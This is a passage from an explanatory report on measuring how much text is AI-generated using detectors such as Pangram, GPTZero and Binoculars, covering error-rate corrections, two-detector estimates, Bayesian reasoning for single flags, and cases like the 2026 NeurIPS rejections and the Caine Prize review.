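Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used this approach to check whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human posting. They compared advice forums on subjects like law and personal finance with hobby forums on subjects like knitting, where a chatbot is less of a substitute. They scored posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25 with Fast-DetectGPT, a detector based on how predictable a text is to a language model, and compared average scores without setting a threshold.

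If machine-written posts score S points higher than human ones, then replacing a share f of the human posts with machine-written ones raises the average by f × S. So the extra growth in machine-written posts on the advice forums is

(change in advice forums' average − change in hobby forums' average) / S

The average fell by 0.102 on the advice forums and by 0.155 on the hobby forums, a difference of 0.053. To measure S, Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models write posts to match 300 real ones from before ChatGPT. S ranged from 2.48, for the model that was easiest to detect, down to 1.56, for the hardest, so the machine-written share grew by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more on the advice forums than on the hobby forums.

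Without the hobby forums as a control group, the fall in scores would have implied that the machine-written share dropped by 4 to 7 percentage points from near zero, which is impossible. But with this control group, we can estimate only the difference between the two shares, which is 2 to 3 points higher for advice posts. If 5% of hobby posts were machine-written by 2024–25, the share of advice posts would be 7% to 8%. If the hobby share were 20%, the advice share would be 22% to 23%.

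A change that affects only one of the groups would bias the estimate. For example, Fast-DetectGPT needs at least 200 characters. The share of posts that long doubled on the hobby forums, from 21% to 42%, but rose by less than half on the advice forums. Adjusting for length made almost no difference to the result, but keeping only posts of 500 characters or more raised the estimate to between 3.5 and 5.6 points.

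Sixty-six placebo tests showed that the numbers of posts in some kinds of forum had been diverging for years before ChatGPT. The scored text covers only one period before ChatGPT, so it provides no similar evidence on whether the groups' writing styles were also diverging.

The method also needs a detector that works on the text being measured. For comments written by the model that was hardest to detect, S was 0.20, so the same change in scores would imply a change in machine-written text eight times as large for comments as for posts. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore made no estimate for that model's comments.

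### What a second detector adds

A monitor who knows the false-positive rate but not the sensitivity can learn more by running two detectors and counting how often they agree. Brooks and colleagues' results for English Wikipedia illustrate this, though they didn't use the results this way.

GPTZero flagged 156 of the 2,909 new articles, Binoculars flagged 96, and 45 were flagged by both. Among the old articles, GPTZero flagged 39, Binoculars flagged 31, and none were flagged by both. The detectors therefore appear to make different mistakes on human text, so practically all 45 shared flags should be correct.

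At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 27 of each detector's flags on the new articles would be false. That leaves 129 correct flags for GPTZero and 69 for Binoculars. GPTZero flagged 45 of the 69 AI-written articles that Binoculars flagged, or 65%. If it also flagged 65% of the AI-written articles that Binoculars missed, there were about 198 AI-written articles in all (129 / 0.65), or 6.8% of new articles. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both.

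This estimate is higher than the 4.4% lower bound because it includes articles that GPTZero missed. It may still be too low, because some AI text is easier than the rest for any detector to recognise. The articles that Binoculars caught would then be easier than average, and GPTZero would catch a larger share of them than of other AI articles.

This can be tested with data from Visokay and colleagues, who ran Binoculars and Open Pangram (a freely available relative of the commercial detector Pangram) on 2,891 English texts known to be AI-generated. Each detector flagged about 72% of the texts, and both flagged 1,670 of them. Applied to these counts, the calculation used for Wikipedia would give a total of about 2,620, which is 9% below the true number.

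### Five million web pages

Visokay and colleagues combined these ideas to estimate AI use on the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, using 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Every page had at least 500 characters of main text. They scored all the pages with Open Pangram, and the English-only and bilingual ones with Binoculars as well.

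The false-positive rates on the 30 snapshots from before 2022 were higher than the 1% measured on benchmark text, and they varied by type of page.

| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English-only, all | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English-only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
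| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Bilingual | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Some combinations, such as short bilingual pages on little-known .gov sites, are too rare for their false-positive rates to be measured well. The statistical model therefore estimates separate effects for language, length, domain type and how well connected the site is to the rest of the web, then adds them on a log-odds scale to get a rate for each combination.

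The sensitivities come from benchmarks and vary between them. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the AI text in different English collections, and the model's uncertainty includes this spread. The only collection for other languages had text from 2023 models, and Open Pangram caught 36% of it.

The two English detectors help because their false flags are independent. They both flagged 5,278 of the 1.77 million old English-only and bilingual pages, almost exactly the 5,422 we would expect by chance. For such a page, the probability that both flag it is

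πβ₁β₂ + (1 − π)α₁α₂

with subscripts for the two detectors. At the false-positive rates for English-only pages and a sensitivity of 72% for each detector, a flag from Open Pangram alone, ignoring Binoculars, is 16 times as likely on an AI page as on a human one. Flags from both are nearly 400 times as likely.

A second detector adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the benchmark texts that Open Pangram missed but 4% of those Open Pangram caught, so the researchers left Pangram 4 out of the model. They used it instead to check the old pages, and it flagged 2 of 20,100. This is good evidence that the baseline contains very little AI text.

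The model estimates that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .edu and .gov.

### How firm is the 24%?

The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it depends on what the researchers assumed about error rates after 2021. They let each rate shift once, at the start of 2022, and limited the size of the shift with a prior (a range of plausible values chosen in advance). For English-only pages, the prior gives about a two-in-three chance that Open Pangram's false-positive rate is now between 2.8% and 7.2%, rather than fixing it at 4.5%.

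When the researchers allowed no shift, the estimate rose to 27.7%, but this version fitted the data much worse. Fifteen versions that allowed a shift and let AI use change over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%.

The estimate for pages without English is less robust because only one detector scored them. It ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across those versions, and much of the difference came from how widely the prior allowed the detector's sensitivity to vary.

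Binoculars also contributed less than its benchmark results suggested. On benchmarks, it caught 34% to 73% of text written wholly or partly by AI. In the model, its sensitivity on web pages is 4.6% before the shift, barely above its false-positive rate, and about 18% after the estimated shift.

The main reason is that the detectors rarely agree on recent pages. Binoculars flags only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flags. If Binoculars caught 73% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 3% of human ones, that overlap would mean that at most about 14% of Open Pangram's flags were correct, and AI use would be far below 24%. In the model, however, the overlap is low because Binoculars misses most AI text.

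This is probably right. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Binoculars flagged none of GPT-5's rewritten abstracts, so it may well miss much of the newer AI text on the web. Pew Research Center ran Pangram 3.3, a commercial version, on 62,370 pages and got overall shares reasonably close to Open Pangram's, which would be surprising if most of Open Pangram's recent flags were false. But the two detectors come from the same company and may share errors. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 only on the old web pages, so their check doesn't settle how many recent flags are correct.

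Open Pangram's sensitivity (β) is also uncertain. It was 72.5% on benchmarks unrelated to the detector's training data and 89.9% on all benchmarks, but the fitted model seems to use a higher figure. The paper reports that, before the shift, β minus the false positive rate (α) reaches 0.97 on English-only and bilingual pages, so β must be at least 97%. The estimated shift then lowers it to about 93%. If sensitivity were 72.5%, the same flags would imply that about 43% of English-only pages contained AI text, rather than 33%.

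The interval also does not account for the fact that pages from the same site tend to resemble each other, because modeling this would have required too much computation. The researchers expect the effect on the estimates to be small, but including it would probably widen the intervals.

### Studies that publish the flagged share

Other studies of the web report the share of pages that a detector flagged, without correcting for errors.

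| Study | Pages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | English pages in the July 2026 snapshot | 10% flagged |
| Pew | those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% flagged |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% flagged |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages in the August 2026 snapshot | 33%, corrected for errors |

Pew also used Open Pangram, but chose a different cutoff to match the results of Pangram 3.3. With this cutoff, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If that rate still holds, at most 9% of the flags in July 2026 were false. Correcting for both false flags and a sensitivity of 72.5% would raise Pew's figure from 10% to about 13%, so detector errors can't explain most of the gap between Pew's figure and that of Visokay and colleagues.

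The studies also prepared the pages differently. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other repeated text, then dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters left. They estimate that without these steps, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. The difference in preparation accounts for part of the gap, but their estimate is still above 10%.

The disagreement is proportionally larger on government sites. Pew's detector flagged 0.8% of .gov pages in early 2026, or about five of 669, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8% for August. Even if Pew's detector caught only 72.5% of AI-drafted pages, its count would imply a share of only about 1%.

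*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, averaged the results of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks on 55,400 articles. Graphite measured the detectors' errors but didn't adjust its result for them. The detectors falsely flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed an average of about 1% of the articles that three recent models wrote on request. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated share of AI-written articles only from 49.9% to 49.6%.

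The correction is this small only if the detectors miss an equally small share of published AI-written articles. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught 75% of the scientific passages that AI wrote in an author's style. If the detectors caught the same percentage of AI-written articles, the true share of articles written by AI would be about 66%.

This also affects Graphite's conclusion that AI use has levelled off. The flagged share of new articles stayed close to 50% from early 2025 to early 2026, but AI use could have risen if detectors were also missing more of it. The low miss rates for recent models are evidence that detectors did not become much less sensitive, at least for articles written from plain prompts.

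Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 to 8.1 since. The two studies measure different things, since the AI share of an archive of all pages would keep rising even if the share of new articles written by AI stayed at half. But if old pages were replaced at a steady rate, growth should slow as the archive approached 50%. So either AI use rose faster on pages that aren't articles, or new pages began to replace old ones more quickly, or at least one study's error rates changed.

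### One flag count, several explanations

Suppose a detector flagged 10% of a journal's manuscripts last year and 15% this year. Last year, models drafted a sixth of the manuscripts, and the detector flagged half of those. Each of the last three rows changes one quantity and holds the other two constant.

| | Prevalence (π) | False-positive rate (α) | Sensitivity (β) | Flagged share (q) | False-positive share (φ) |
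|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 17% | 2% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| This year, if AI use rose | 27% | 2% | 50% | 15% | 10% |
| This year, if human style drifted | 17% | 8% | 50% | 15% | 44% |
| This year, if AI text became easier to detect | 17% | 2% | 80% | 15% | 11% |

The editor sees only the column for q, which is the same in all three versions of this year. Testing more manuscripts would give a more precise estimate of the 15%, but wouldn't show which row is right, because one number can't determine three unknowns.

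With a second detector, the editor has three numbers: the share of documents flagged by each detector and the share flagged by both. But there are five unknowns, because each detector has its own α and β. A pre-AI baseline supplies the two false-positive rates, leaving three unknowns, so the problem can be solved, as in the Wikipedia example. If human style has changed since the baseline, those rates are unknown again.

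If each detector had the same error rates in two groups of manuscripts, comparing the groups would give six numbers from which to estimate six unknowns. But error rates would differ greatly between English-only and bilingual web pages.

Visokay and colleagues ran into this problem in a smaller trial of their model, where they let the detectors' false-positive rates change gradually from one snapshot to the next instead of shifting once. The model then attributed much of the recent rise in flags to more false positives, and its final estimate of AI use fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how quickly the rates could change. This version fitted the data about as well as the single-shift version, so the researchers describe their final figure as conditional on the assumption that false-positive rates changed only once.

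For watermarked text, the upper limit on AI use depends on an assumption about editing, so Ye recommends calculating the limit under a range of assumptions and publishing all the results. A monitor could do the same with a stylometric detector by reporting prevalence for several plausible values of α and β.

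## When is a flag enough to act on one document?

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 manuscripts, and language models drafted 2% of them. Its detector flags 1% of human-written manuscripts and 70% of machine-drafted ones, so it makes 98 false flags and 140 correct ones. An editor who knows these error rates can correct the flagged share of 2.38% and estimate the true prevalence to within about 0.4 percentage points, because the correction needs only the number of false flags, which is fairly predictable. But to reject a manuscript fairly, the editor has to know whether its flag is false, and people wrote 41% of the flagged manuscripts.

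### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. For a flag, the ratio is β / α, which is 70 for this detector. Bayes' theorem then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × β / α

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone runs the detector, that a model drafted the document, and the posterior odds are those odds after a flag.

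| | Prior of 2% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 2 / 98 = 0.020 | 30 / 70 = 0.43 |
| Posterior odds after a flag | 1.4 | 30 |
| Probability that a model drafted it | 59% | 97% |

Whether 97% is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If rejecting an honest author is 20 times as bad as accepting a machine-drafted paper, the editor should reject only when the posterior odds that the paper is machine-drafted exceed 20 to 1. With this detector, a flag gives odds that high only if the prior probability is above 22%.

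The ratio of 70 is an average over all flagged scores, and a score just above the threshold is weaker evidence. If human and machine scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the ratio at the threshold is only 13. A manuscript with that score has a 21% chance of being machine-drafted if the prior is 2%, and an 85% chance if it is 30%.

A flag from a stricter detector can be convincing even when the prior is low. Pangram flagged one of the 5,000 old abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno gave it, and their 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate reaches 0.11%. With a sensitivity of 70% and a prior of 2%, a flag would be correct about 99% of the time at the observed false-positive rate and 93% at the top of the interval.

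### Comparable writers

The prior should be the share of machine-drafted text among documents that similar people wrote for the same purpose, under the same rules and at about the same time. This share can vary widely even within one conference. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, ran Pangram on submissions to two of its tracks. Pangram classified at least 90% of the text as AI-generated in 42.7% of the position papers, which argue for a point of view, but in only 9.3% of the papers about datasets and evaluations. An editor who used the position-paper figure as the prior for a dataset paper would greatly overestimate the chance that it was machine-drafted.

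Estimates for the whole web are even less useful as priors for one author. Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated or AI-edited text on 11.6% of pages from the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked, but these figures don't measure how often people use AI to write short stories.

Using a narrower comparison group may be unfair. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of the international applicants that Isley and colleagues studied, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. If a university used these shares as priors, an honest international applicant would face more suspicion because of what other people did. The university could reasonably refuse to use them, even if they would make its decisions more accurate on average.

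The false-positive rate must also come from comparable writers, since it is higher for some people than for others.

### What "mixed" verdicts did to admissions essays

Isley and colleagues had to decide which verdicts would count as AI use. GPTZero and Pangram can each label an essay "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero also gives a confidence level. The researchers tested several rules on essays from 2020 to 2022, when nearly every flag should have been false. Each applicant submitted about five essays, and the table shows how many applicants had at least one flagged.

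| Verdicts counted as AI | Essays flagged, 2020–22 | Applicants flagged, 2020–22 | Applicants flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% | 0.5% to 1.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6% to 1.0% | 2.9% to 4.3% | 71.5% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% | 4.7% to 6.8% | 75.6% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% | 45.9% |
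| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% | 63.0% |

GPTZero's false-positive rate for essays rose about tenfold from its strictest rule to its loosest, and Pangram's rose more than tenfold when "mixed" verdicts counted as flags. The researchers based their main analysis on the two rules that flagged fewer than 1% of the earlier applicants on average.

AI use was so common by 2025 that at most about 2% of the applicants flagged by GPTZero's loosest rule that year would have been false positives, assuming the rule's false-positive rate had not changed. But an applicant who did not use AI would have had about a 6% chance of being flagged, compared with 0.8% under GPTZero's strictest rule. A university that looked only at the share of correct flags would miss this difference.

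The table also suggests that the false flags were spread across many applicants. In 2020, GPTZero's loosest rule flagged 1.4% of essays, and it flagged at least one essay from 6.4% of applicants with five essays. That second figure would have been about 6.8% if the errors had been independent, and 1.4% if the rule had flagged every essay by the same people. A few applicants may still have had several false flags, but for most people a second essay would have been a useful check on the first. The researchers also found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test.

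Admissions officers were much less accurate than the detectors. Five of them judged up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classified 67.8% as AI-written. If GPTZero's labels were correct, an officer's suspicion had a likelihood ratio of only about 2, which would raise a 2% prior to 4%.

Such suspicions may still have affected admissions. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even when the researchers adjusted for quality. In 2023 and 2024, when the office used no detector, and after adjustment for the rest of the application, each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of this gap. But an institution that avoids detectors may still penalise people for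 AI use on weaker evidence.

### Choosing a list with few false flags

An editor with many manuscripts may want to select some for closer inspection while keeping the share of human-written ones small. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) does this using each manuscript's p-value, which, as in conformal calibration, is roughly the share of baseline documents that score at least as high.

For ten documents and a target of at most 10% false flags, the steps are:

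1. Compare each document with the same baseline, say 999 old documents, to get its p-value.
2. Rank the documents from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Give each document a limit equal to its rank divided by ten, times the 10% target.
4. Find the last document in the ranking whose p-value is no higher than its limit.
5. Select that document and all those ranked before it.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Selected? |
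|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.6% | 2% | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3.2% | 3% | no | yes |
| 4 | 3.7% | 4% | yes | yes |
| 5 | 6.8% | 5% | no | no |
| 6 | 19% | 6% | no | no |
| 7 | 31% | 7% | no | no |
| 8 | 52% | 8% | no | no |
| 9 | 74% | 9% | no | no |
| 10 | 93% | 10% | no | no |

The procedure selects the third document, even though its p-value is above its limit, because the fourth document's p-value is within its limit. A cutoff at the fourth document's p-value, 3.7%, would flag an average of 0.37 documents if people had written all ten. It flags four, so at most about 9% of the flags should be false. This is the ceiling α / q from earlier, except that the procedure sets α to keep the ceiling below the target. With a target of 1%, it would select only the first document.

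The target applies to the average over many lists, so a single list of four might contain no false flags or two. If people wrote all the documents, the procedure should flag nothing at least 90% of the time, whereas a fixed 1% threshold would flag about ten of every 1,000 documents.

The guarantee assumes that new human-written documents are as likely to get high scores as those in the baseline. If drift has doubled the chance of a high score, up to 20% of the selected documents could be falsely flagged on average. The documents also have to be independent of one another, or related in a way that tends to push their scores in the same direction. Comparing them all with one baseline does not break the guarantee, because it relates them in this way.

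If the baseline is small, the list can be empty. With 999 old documents, no p-value can be below 0.1%. If there are 1,000 new documents and the target is 10%, the procedure selects either at least ten of them or none.

### The NeurIPS rejections

In 2026, the chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes to the final text. They rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total. For another 123, they asked the authors for evidence that they had followed the policy.

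Pangram divides a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags those above 75%, and the paper's score is the share of passages flagged. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. Because a long passage can mix human and AI text, the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words for their decisions, which reduced the number of papers scoring at least 90% by about 70%.

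| Score | Other condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | none | 77 | rejected |
| at least 80% | an author had several solo papers, at least one above this score, or had another rejected paper | 79 | rejected |
| at least 50% | authors denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | rejected |
| 80% to 90% | none | 123 | rejected unless the authors provided evidence |

Authors in the last group could submit a version history to show that the paper's substance came before the AI edits and that people had checked the result. If a convincing history is ten times as likely for a paper that followed the rules as for one that broke them, it reduces odds of 30 to 1 against the author to 3 to 1. The chairs did not normally allow appeals from the first three groups. They argued that authors who use AI extensively should document their process, because reviewers shouldn't have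 to tell responsible use from irresponsible use.

As a check, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability in computing. None scored 50% or higher. With a sample of that size, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.3%, in which case about 19 of the 178 rejected papers could be false positives. The chairs cite audits of Pangram that put the rate at 0.1% or less, which would make the expected number less than one. However, the chairs scored the 2022 papers in long passages, so neither figure applies to the rule they used for rejections.

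Light AI editing is a more likely source of wrongful rejections. The chairs had GPT-5.5 proofread and lightly edit ten human passages, and Pangram flagged none of the edited versions. But ten passages are too few to rule out a high error rate, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts that a model had lightly revised. Some of the rejected authors may have used AI only for light editing, which the policy allowed.

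PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports that one rejected researcher objected that the detector, Pangram, was uncalibrated, and ran it on papers by the track's own chairs. The scores ranged from 24% to 69%. We don't know whether those authors used AI, so the scores don't prove Pangram was wrong. None reached 80%, but under the chairs' rules, a score of 69% was enough to reject a paper whose authors had not declared AI use.

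Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes a debate over whether the procedure was circular. The rise in scores between 2025 and 2026 doesn't validate Pangram, because high scores can't show that a detector is accurate. The 2022 papers are better evidence because we know from their date, not from Pangram's scores, that humans almost certainly wrote them.

### The Caine Prize review

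In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, worth about $13,000, for his short story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, The Atlantic reported that Pangram classified almost the whole story as AI-generated.

Kundizeza denied using AI. He told the Associated Press that the story drew on his own family's life and that AI is biased against people like him (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). When people pointed to differences from his earlier work, he replied that writers can change style and improve over five years. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, said she wished The Atlantic had investigated further before publishing (BBC, 2026, *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*).

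The organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of four drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. On 11 November, the Caine Prize announced that it had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. It added that "AI detection tools alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship."

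The Atlantic defended its article in a statement to NPR (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026), noting that the same detector had classified all 25 previous winners as human. This is weak evidence about the false-positive rate for such stories, because a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of them would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 25. Larger tests on other kinds of writing suggest a much lower rate, but those results may not apply to contemporary African fiction.

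The number of stories checked also matters. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, reports that Pangram's own audits found a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. More than 7,800 writers entered the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, according to Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*. At that rate, a scan of 7,800 human-written stories would produce 0.8 false flags on average. Readers who hear about only the flagged story can't tell how many others were checked.

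Other prizes have handled accusations differently. NPR reports that the Commonwealth Foundation reviewed the case of its winner, Jamir Nazir, and found the allegations unfounded. But it then suspended the next year's award, according to *Commonwealth Short Story Prize suspends 2027 edition over 2026 AI issues* (2026). The organisers of France's Prix Goncourt investigated a novel by Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from their longlist, although he denied using AI.

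The Caine Prize now requires an AI declaration for every story. Under the 2027 rules, a writer must also consent before anyone scans a story with a detector, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026).

### Strict detectors and other evidence

Jabarian and Imas make the best case for relying on commercial detectors. They tested three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and novels, and on matching texts by four language models. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more AI text, and it still worked on text that a "humanizer" program had disguised. The open detector often did little better than guessing, so we can't infer much about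 one detector from evidence that another is unreliable.

At the 0.5% cap, with a sensitivity of 90% and a prior of 2%, about 21% of flags would be false. Half of the human texts in the study were excerpts from novels published before 2000, which may be weak evidence of how often the detector flags living writers. New models can also make a flag weaker evidence. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 20%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 180 to 40. Jabarian and Imas expect performance to change and call for regular public audits.

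US federal courts assess evidence of this kind under the Daubert standard. Mikros explains that judges consider whether a method is testable, has been peer reviewed, has a known error rate, follows set standards and is widely accepted by experts. A detector's average error rate would only partly answer the question of error rate, because the court would need the rate for the version of the detector used and for writing like the disputed document.

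A flag can still be useful before there is enough evidence for a penalty. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the ICLR conference's 2026 policy was to use detectors only to choose papers for its chairs to examine. The chairs could then look for false claims or invented references, which are violations whether or not the authors used AI. A false flag would take some of a chair's time but would not by itself get the paper rejected.
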